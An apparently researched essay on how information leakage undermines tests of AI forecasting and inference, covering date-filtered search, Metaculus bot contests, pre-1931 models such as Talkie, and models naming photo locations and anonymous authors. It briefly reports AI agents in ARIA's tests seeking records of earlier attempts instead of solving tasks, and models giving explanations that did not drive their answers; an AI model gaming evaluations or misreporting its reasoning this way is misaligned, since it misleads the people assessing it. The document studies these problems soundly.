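They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. For each one, they collected about 100 pages through Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model that knew the outcomes then graded each page on how much it revealed that nobody could have known on that day.

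| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

As in the search of Olmo 3's training data, rare grading errors could inflate these figures. One wrong decision in every 200 pages would flag about 39% of questions even if there were no real leaks. El Lahib and colleagues checked 134 pages by hand and agreed with the grader on 76%, but that sample is too small to rule out such an error rate. However, random errors would usually flag only one page per affected question, and the questions in their follow-up experiment had 2.6 flagged pages on average. The examples they describe are also clearly real leaks.

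They found four mechanisms. The most obvious is that people update old pages. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated to list launches up to 2023.

A web page can also leak later information through the content around its main article. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

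Some pages show the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A researcher who checked the displayed dates would still have included it.

In the last mechanism, a page leaks the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

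To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 93 yes-or-no questions that opened after its training cutoff. Every question had at least one page that gave the answer. When the model saw only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than saying 50% every time. When it saw only pages with major later information or the answer, the score fell to 0.108. (Their summary gives these as 0.24 and 0.10.)

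Leaked pages would probably improve the score less in an ordinary backtest, because the model would read them among dozens of clean ones, and for 59% of questions Google returned no page with the answer. The grader also knew the outcomes, so it could have mistaken a clean old page for a leak because the page pointed to the correct outcome. Any such page would have improved the score too.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when every page it returns predates them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. These pages may well have existed in 2018, but a search engine of that time would have been less likely to rank them near the top. Filters that check the text of a page cannot catch this. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older or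 much simpler search engine, though it would also find fewer useful pages.

Several safeguards together can stop most of the simpler leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined a date filter with a language model that removed suspicious results, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked the websites that would settle the questions. A second language model still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining results, compared with about a third of the pages in the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo. Even at that rate, a system that read 50 results per question would see at least one such result on about half its questions, if the leaks were spread evenly.

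### Questions that answer themselves

The third route is hindsight in choosing the questions, as with the visitor from 2035 who asked about alien life. Paleka and colleagues also give a realistic question that someone could have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 knows the answer is no and may include the question.

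But she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. If she had still been alive in 2025, the researcher would have had to leave the question out, so a model with access to the date of the backtest can deduce that the answer is no. An honest forecaster who gave her a 40% chance in 2021 would have a squared error of 0.16, while the model can forecast 0% and get a perfect score.

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by the time of the test, whichever it turned out to be. A question about whether the Queen would live to her 97th birthday, in April 2023, would have been safe. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

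Questions that researchers write from old news stories have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly. The set already included altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, but these didn't remove the clues.

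### Live contests

A live contest prevents leakage by all three routes, because the model makes its forecast before the outcome exists, when not even the tester can know it.

Since 2024, Metaculus has run such contests between AI systems, known as bots, and professional forecasters. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

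Metaculus then combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and ten bots' forecasts into another. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. This prevents selective reporting, because luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for every season. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

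| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a difference at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time. This does not prove they were equal, since a real difference of a few points could go unnoticed in one season. In spring, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. But the bots' improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck.

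The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helped only if the bots were good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

Other live results are at least as favourable to AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) reported the first AI victory in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which people also enter. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup in August 2026.

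The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. He considers it an open problem how well this carries over to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

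A live contest can still leak other people's opinions to a model. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. According to Murphy, three leading systems on ForecastBench received that price in their prompts, and so did his own. In his backtest, his system did not do significantly better on the 200 market questions than someone who repeated the price. A model that matches human forecasters after seeing their forecasts may be useful, but it has not shown that it could reach those forecasts alone. Metaculus's comparison is stronger evidence on this point because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, although they could still read expert opinion in the news.

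The live record also helps in judging older backtests. Paleka and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 which suggested that language models could already rival human forecasters. Some of these papers relied on backtests with date-filtered search. In the live contest that began in July 2024, the professionals clearly beat the bots. The papers tested different systems and mostly compared them with crowds of ordinary forecasters, who may be easier to beat than a team of professionals. Still, the contest result is a good reason to doubt that the backtests measured only forecasting ability. The bots caught up by 2026, but the evidence for that comes from forecasts they made before anyone knew the outcomes.

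## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

Researchers can get much the same protection as in a live contest, without the wait, by training a model from scratch on old text alone. If all the model's training data dates from before 1931, they can ask it about anything that has happened since.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

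The 1911 model would have a good start, because by then Einstein had published special relativity and argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The model would have to work out general relativity from there.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model they knew of that was trained only on historical text. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

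They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing power, but on recent web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages were only 30% as efficient as those trained on human transcriptions.

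### A hundred attempts at Python

Levine and colleagues call historical models "contamination-free by construction", which would allow experiments that are impossible with ordinary models. For example, nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer, so a historical model that writes a working program must have learned how from the prompt.

Historical models and their modern twins were tested on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with some randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with size. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a function in the prompt.

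In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed "+ 5" to "- 5".

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, and the model could have read about such ciphers, which date back to Julius Caesar. But the prompt supplied everything except the minus sign. If the model had only a 3% chance of making that change on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time. Levine and colleagues don't report how many attempts were correct, which would be more informative than knowing that at least one was. Asking for a function that encodes the message twice would also help show whether the model changes the sign only when the task requires it.

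The experiment also needs a run without the examples, like the run without the grammar book in the Kalamang test. If the model still wrote Python, some modern text must have got into its training data.

### Roosevelt in 1936

Some later text certainly got into the training data. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president in 1936 and what important laws he had signed, its answer included Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, among them the "National Recovery Act of 1933".

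The names of the laws are stronger evidence of a leak than Roosevelt's name, because the model could hardly have guessed them. New York had just re-elected Roosevelt governor when the training data was supposed to end, and he was an obvious candidate for president. The model's recall was patchy, since it gave the wrong year for two of the laws.

Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the finished model in one place and to an earlier version, with 7 billion weights, in another. Either way, the finished model has leaks, since it can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

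*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information several historical models had about later events. The models answered questions about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and another model graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to give the right year and add something correct that was not in the question. Talkie passed on 34.5% of the 719 events from before its cutoff and on none of the 1,025 later ones. Without the year requirement, it passed on 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones (about nine events).

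Talkie therefore seems to have learned little about the world after 1930. But the test could easily miss a leak, because Talkie failed on nearly two-thirds of the events its training text should have covered, and a few stray documents would affect the results much less than years of newspapers. In an earlier run, Talkie had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

### How later text gets in

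Levine and colleagues name two common ways that later text gets into the training data. A modern document may have the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or an old book may include a later introduction or footnotes. They filtered the data with a program that used short sequences of words to recognise documents containing anachronisms, and they are working on a better one. When Talkie was released, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing talkie* that the model was public but its training data was not. Outsiders can therefore prompt Talkie, but they can't search its training data for the document that mentioned Roosevelt's laws.

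Luo and colleagues could search the training data of their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. These facts got in because the catalogue dated some journals and series by the year they began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so the filter let in a later volume that described the new republic. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so the filter also let in a passage about Martin Luther King.

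The match is not exact, because TypewriterLM dated the republic to 27 November and the volume gives 18 October. By the standards Stevenson set for cryptomnesia, Luo and colleagues have found a likely route but have not proved that the model used this particular passage.

Misdating is a bigger problem in Classical Chinese, because the main collections of old books don't record publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a model trained only on text up to 1840, and at first dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it correctly gave the next one, which began in 1851.

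Liu then had Claude date the books from their titles and opening lines, deleted paragraphs that contained certain later names, and trained a new model. Those names had almost disappeared from the data, but this showed only that the deletion had worked. Liu therefore searched for signs of later text other than those the filter had used, and found at least four whole books that appeared to date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests on the new model had revealed none of this material, so a historical model that passes such tests may still have later text in its training data.

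Even a correctly dated book can pick up modern facts during transcription. Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription programs, which are built on modern AI models, tend to invent such facts and insert them into the old text.

### Modern teachers

For post-training, Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to prefer the higher-rated ones. Finally, they trained it on its own conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this made Talkie more modern. After post-training, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a web article.

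Claude might also have passed modern facts to Talkie, but Luo and colleagues' results show little sign of it. Talkie met the easier standard on 0.3% of later events (about three) before this training and 0.9% (about nine) afterwards. Its score on earlier events rose much more, from 8.8% to 53.3%. The training probably just made the model better at stating facts it had already learned.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They trained it only on answers whose words all came from a passage written before 1913, apart from common words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, but people checked them for modern knowledge.

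### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date is much cheaper than training one only on old text. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. In one task, they chose 304 events that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters. They told the model to assume that it was a week, a month or a year before the event, then asked for the event's exact date. They counted only events that the model could date correctly without this instruction, so a correct answer meant that it had used later knowledge. The table shows how often this happened.

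| Model | Assumed date | Given only the date | Also told not to use later information | Asked to check its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | a week before | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | a year before | 12.1% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a week before | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a year before | 27.9% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | a week before | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |
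| Gemini 1.5 Pro | a year before | 86.1% | 71.7% | 3.8% |

The question itself reveals that the event will happen, so the only proper response is to decline to answer. The data may also contain errors. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the assumed date is 28 January 2012, but the ship, the *Costa Concordia*, had run aground two weeks earlier.

A low figure in the table means the model didn't state the answer, but it may still have used what it knew. Another task asked for the share prices of seven technology companies a year ahead, and counted a forecast as a leak if it came within 3% of the true price. An instruction to ignore later information cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average difference between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, more than most of the shares cost. A forecaster who didn't know the future would have stayed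 much closer to the analysts, so GPT-4o may have avoided the true prices by giving absurd ones.

No instruction worked well when the task was to list important research papers published before a given date. The leakage rate was at least 38% for every model and every prompt.

These models are now old. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that stronger models leak less but still don't reliably keep to a cutoff. On questions about events, average leakage was 40% when the assumed date was one day before the event and 27.9% when it was 30 days before. Training a model to check its answers against the cutoff worked better than any prompt.

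Disguising the question doesn't reliably help either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a modern model could tell which of two rival proposals had reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the names and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when every name was replaced. But it still got relativity right every time because it recognised the formula, so a modern model can't take Hassabis's test even with the names removed.

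### Looking for relativity

The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text written before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on it. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics or relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. Most of the time it failed, and it often just imitated the language of old physics books.

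The remark about pulses is not strong evidence of rediscovery, because many books from before 1900 discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The cutoff was also not always strict. Hla, writing as mhla, says in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard model includes some data from after 1900, and he offers a stricter version without it. He built his physics reasoning models on a model further trained on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. In 1900, Max Planck proposed that energy comes in separate packets, so those texts may have mentioned the idea.

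Hla's own knowledge of the answer may also have helped the model. He gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led to general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that the hard part of Einstein's work was reaching his starting assumptions with very little data, and that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions that followed. If so, Hla gave the model much of the hard part by supplying the thought experiment.

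The choice of observations was also a hint, because physicists in 1900 didn't know which of their unsolved problems needed a new theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers found another planet, Neptune. They looked for another planet when Mercury strayed too, but explaining Mercury's orbit took general relativity. A fairer test would include some problems that, like that of Uranus, didn't need a new theory, and would use blind judges to mark the answers.

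Hla also rewarded some versions for reasoning about why the old physics failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one that he trained this way on the photoelectric effect and two other puzzles. He saved it at the point in training where its test score was highest, so part of that score may be luck.

Leaks and hints can only have helped the model, so its failures are more convincing than its occasional successes. But those failures are weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Hla's model got 36.7% on easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. Talkie got 55.8%, and a small modern model got 77.4%.

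*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests the alternative of testing models in artificial worlds whose hidden laws appear in no book. Zhang Jiaxin describes a similar experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who gave a model simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Invented worlds don't prevent every leak, though. When ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, ran such tests, some AI agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

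*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers unsolved problems the strongest test. It recommends recording the question, the information available to the system and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. Developers can't steer a model towards an answer nobody knows, but someone still has to check that the answer hasn't already been published.

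## Naming the place in a photograph and the author of a text

Training a model only on old text is an expensive way to make sure it hasn't seen the answer. A cheaper way is to ask about something nobody has published, such as an old holiday photograph or an abandoned draft. Many people tried this in 2025 and 2026, after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's o3 had named the beach in a photograph that showed little more than sand and sky, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the author of 125 words of unpublished text.

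Using unpublished material rules out only the simplest leak. The model can still get the answer from the photograph's metadata, the user's account or a web search. It can also succeed by naming the most popular place or writer.

### Six pictures

Piper's photograph showed Marina State Beach, in Monterey, California. People compared the feat to GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Sceptics suggested that o3 had read the photograph's metadata, hidden data that can include where it was taken. They also suspected that it had traced her internet address or used earlier conversations that mentioned where she lived.

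In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying to block these routes. He used one scene from Street View and several old photographs of his own that were not online. To remove the metadata, he pasted a screenshot of each picture into a drawing program and saved it. He also flipped the pictures left to right, which made them harder to match with stored images. Only one of the pictures he used came from within a thousand miles of where he was, so knowing his location would have helped little.

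| Picture | True place | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain (Street View) | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Blades of grass | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
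| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| The house with that grass | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander concluded that Piper's result was neither cheating nor coincidence. His controls were good, but o3's first answer was right for only one of the five unpublished pictures. He was also impressed that o3 correctly named the Mekong as its fourth guess for the picture of brown water. The number of large muddy rivers is limited, so a fourth guess could be right by chance, and a tester should decide beforehand how many guesses will count.

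His case therefore depends heavily on Nepal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader objected that Everest is the first place anyone would think of for a flag among high, bare rocks, and that Everest's base camp is about three kilometres from Gorak Shep. Alexander replied that o3 had been referring to the trail to the camp, which was closer to the true location than the camp itself. He then tested o3 on two more mountains. It identified the upper slopes of Mount Fuji, but placed a close-up of Mount Olympus in the American Midwest. Given the full picture, it chose a mountain in France and ranked Olympus third.

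Another reader tested ten photographs and reported every result. The model came within about 3 kilometres on four of them, in two cases after the reader asked for a more exact answer. It missed three by 230 to 760 kilometres and the other three by at least 3,800, including a photograph of central Illinois that it placed in Japan. The reader noticed that it did best on places that tourists often photograph. Other people reported poor results with photographs of streets in Siberia and mountains in Kyrgyzstan.

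Favouring popular places is a sensible way to guess and a form of inference. But it means a tester who chooses a famous beach will get a more impressive result than one who chooses a suburban street. Piper's beach and Alexander's trail in Nepal were both tourist spots.

### False coordinates and real web searches

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, tested whether o3 was locating photos from their metadata by giving it false coordinates. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes a picture of what looked like coffee country in the Andes, with coordinates for a suburb of Bangkok. When Patterson prompted o3 to read the coordinates, o3 rejected them as inconsistent with the scene.

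A model that relied blindly on metadata would have answered Bangkok. But coordinates that clash with the picture are easy to dismiss, and o3 might still have used true ones. Removing the metadata, as Alexander did, is the safer control. A wrong guess can also suggest that a model didn't read the coordinates, since it would have had no reason to guess wrong if it had. When Willison tried o3 on his own photograph, it first named a town about 200 miles away and gave the right one, El Granada in California, as its second guess.

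Patterson also played five rounds against o3. He guessed better in three of them, but o3 narrowly won on points because its best guesses were so close to the correct locations. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes his admission that web search probably mattered in a round set in Austria, where o3 mentioned a website that named the town. He added that o3 was still very capable in the rounds where it didn't search.

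Even when a photograph is unpublished, a search can find other pictures of the same place or the address of a shop in the background. Someone who just wants to know where the photograph was taken may not mind this, but a tester has to switch search off to find out what o3 can infer from the picture alone. Piper's prompt, which Alexander also used, let o3 search once the user agreed.

In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), Goedecke tested models on a larger set of 200 photographs. He collected them from public websites and checked that they contained no metadata. o3's median error was 83 kilometres, and 58 of its 200 guesses were within 25 kilometres of the true place. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse, with median errors of 163 and 157 kilometres.

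Readers worried that these photographs were in the models' training data. Goedecke replied that the models would have done better if they had been, but this doesn't follow, because models don't retain most of their training data. His test is therefore good evidence that o3 is useful for locating photographs, but weaker evidence about photographs it wasn't trained on. Alexander's test used pictures that weren't in the training data, but too few of them.

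### Whether the stated reasons explain the answer

When Piper asked o3 how it had recognised the beach, its answer listed the colour and grain of the sand, the surf, a kite and the grey winter sky. According to that answer, the sand matched many beaches in California. These clues might narrow the search to a stretch of coast, but not to one beach. Either o3 used details missing from its answer, or it picked a likely beach and happened to be right. Patterson found o3's explanations more convincing in his own games, where most of its descriptions of signs and road markings were accurate and pointed towards the right place.

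The reasons o3 gives may be plausible but not the ones that produced its answer. A tester can check by changing the clue. If o3 gives the same answer with the kite painted out, it didn't need the kite.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran this kind of check on Claude Opus 5.5, which judged whether people or AI had written various texts. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people, it cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year in 190 texts to 2026. At most four verdicts changed, no more than when they simply repeated the question. The dates therefore had almost no influence on the verdicts, although they were reasonable evidence to cite.

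Piper's prompt for o3 provides similar evidence. After each mistake, she asked the model how it could have avoided the error and added its advice to the prompt, which became very long. In Goedecke's test, o3 did slightly worse with this prompt than with a short one, with a median error of 102 kilometres instead of 83. The difference may be luck, but a large benefit would have shown up in 200 photographs. The model's advice evidently didn't identify what would make it better at the task.

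### Piper's drafts

In April 2026 Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the opening of an unpublished column that compared the Ukrainian comedy *Servant of the People* with *The West Wing*. Claude named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both much better-known bloggers than Piper.

Piper describes her checks in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She had switched off Claude's memory of past conversations and was using its private mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer. So did Piper when she used the API, a direct connection for programmers that bypasses the app and its stored preferences. These checks make it unlikely that Claude identified her from her account.

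Claude also named Piper as the author of a pupil's progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of the novel to identify her. The essay's topic was a clue, since it was about competitive debating, which she had publicly written about doing. Piper called Claude's reasons "absolute nonsense". For instance, it claimed that effective altruists, with whom she is associated, famously love the film she had reviewed.

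Piper reported failures too. Claude could not identify friends who had published little under their own names. When she gave it messages that one friend had written in a private group chat, it guessed two other members of the group, including Piper herself. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend. Piper thought it had picked up stylistic habits that the group shared.

### Other writers try it

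FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel. Claude needed even fewer words from the eulogy she gave for her mother, from which she had removed the most specific details. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Claude also identified Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book. That is a much weaker test, since Claude may have trained on the book.

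A more surprising success involved Stevens, a far less famous writer. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes giving Opus 4.7 a newly written passage about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing. The model named Stevens in at least 90% of attempts on one day and about 15% on the next, for no known reason.

Some readers of *Claude knows who you are* on the forum LessWrong reported that Claude named them from a few paragraphs, while others reported that it failed with every text they tried. One found that the system prompt contained the user's approximate location even in private mode. This could help Claude identify an author, because another reader's Claude recognised Stevens's passage only after being told that the author was British. Stevens still succeeded at least once with a connection routed through Poland, so the location wasn't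 always necessary.

Stored preferences can make a model's guesses worse as well as better. One reader of Piper's article couldn't reproduce her result at first, because Claude kept naming writers listed in the reader's preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

*Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never identified Stevens. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained it not to identify people. If so, its failures are weak evidence about what it could infer.

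These anecdotes can't provide a success rate, because people are more likely to publish a success than a failure. Piper wrote that she has "secret AI benchmarks I only reveal when they fall", in a post quoted by SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026). The reports about Opus 4.7 that Gwern (2023) collected in *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* have titles that describe successes. One LessWrong reader imagined a thousand people trying the test, of whom ten succeed and declare the end of anonymity while the others say nothing.

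### Style, subject or a favourite name

Claude could have named Piper for any of three reasons. It may have recognised her word choice and sentence structure. It may have inferred from the subject and opinions that she was a likely author. Or it may name her for many essays of this kind, whoever wrote them.

There is some evidence for the last explanation. Besides the friend's messages, one blogger reported that Claude confidently attributed the blogger's most-read post to Piper. A reader of her article suggested that the request itself was a cue, since Piper is known for asking models to guess authors, and Claude might therefore consider her whenever someone asks it to do so.

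How much this matters depends on how often Claude names Piper as the author of other people's work. If it did so for half of such texts, it would get five in a row right by luck about 3% of the time. If it did so for one text in ten, that would happen about once in 100,000 times. Nobody measured the rate, and the calculation assumes that Piper didn't choose the five texts after seeing the answers.

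A text's subject and its author's background explain some of the other results. Claude correctly recognised several posts by Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer in the rationalist community around LessWrong. But another Finnish rationalist reported that Claude kept attributing his writing to Sotala. Sotala also noticed that Claude's other guesses were all people from the same community, often with very different styles. The jiu-jitsu passage is better evidence that Claude can recognise an author's style, because its subject did not point to Stevens.

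Recognising an author from their subject is still inference. It depends on the author's other writing being in the training data, but it is not leakage, because none of that writing states who wrote the new text. However, it is not recognition of style, and it would fail if the author wrote about an unexpected subject.

### A test with foils

A better test needs several authors and a known rate of lucky guesses. Suppose five bloggers from the same country and community, with similar amounts of published work, agree to take part. The tester gives them four subjects that none has written about, such as a bus journey or how to make soup. Each blogger writes a 300-word text on each subject without mentioning personal details, which produces 20 texts.

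The tester gives the model one text at a time through the API, in a new session with search switched off. The model chooses from the same five names, shuffled each time. The four wrong names are called foils. All five people write about every subject, so the subject can't reveal the author. If Kelsey Piper is one of the five, a model that always answers "Kelsey Piper" will get exactly four right.

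Guessing at random would also give four hits on average. The probability of getting at least k hits is

P(k or more) = the sum of C(20, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(20−i), for i from k to 20

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 texts are the hits. For eight or more hits this is about 0.03, and for ten or more about 0.003.

That figure would be badly wrong if the texts contained cues. If British spelling and a mention of snow let the model rule out three names each time, it would average ten hits by guessing between the remaining two, and its chance of getting at least ten would be 59%. Selective reporting would also make the figure misleading. If 100 people each ran the test on a model with no ability, the chance that at least one would see ten or more hits is about 23%. The tester should therefore preregister the test and report every trial, including refusals.

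Stevens's results are a reason to test each text on several days, but five answers about one text aren't five independent tests. The tester should decide beforehand how to combine the answers, for example by taking the most frequent one. Success would show that the model can tell these five people apart, which is easier than picking one of them from everyone who writes online.

In one experiment, *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) asked three open models to pick each text's author from a list of candidates, using only labels that said nothing about how the authors wrote. The best model got 43.3% right with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen. Guessing among three candidates would get 33.3% right on average, and with only 30 texts, luck would produce a score of at least 43.3% about one time in six.

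### Controlled studies of authorship

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested authorship without asking a model for a name. They trained separate copies of the small model GPT-2 from scratch, each on one author's books, and measured how well each copy predicted text it had not seen. For all eight authors, the copy trained on an author's books predicted that author's other writing best.

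These models can't be biased towards famous names, because they never output a name. But an author's books often share subjects and characters, which also make the text easier to predict. A book of disputed authorship within a series is a fairer test. The fifteenth *Oz* book first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, but the method attributed it to his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars already had. Both wrote about Oz, so the method couldn't distinguish the two authors by setting alone.

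Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, also used the probabilities a model gives to words. This worked much better than directly asking models of a similar size whether two texts had the same author. A model may therefore contain information about style that it doesn't use when asked who wrote a text.

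Desai and colleagues came closest to a large version of Piper's test. They gave models one text at a time, with no list of candidates, web search or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest set was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, handled these reviews.

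| Model | Reviewers correctly named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
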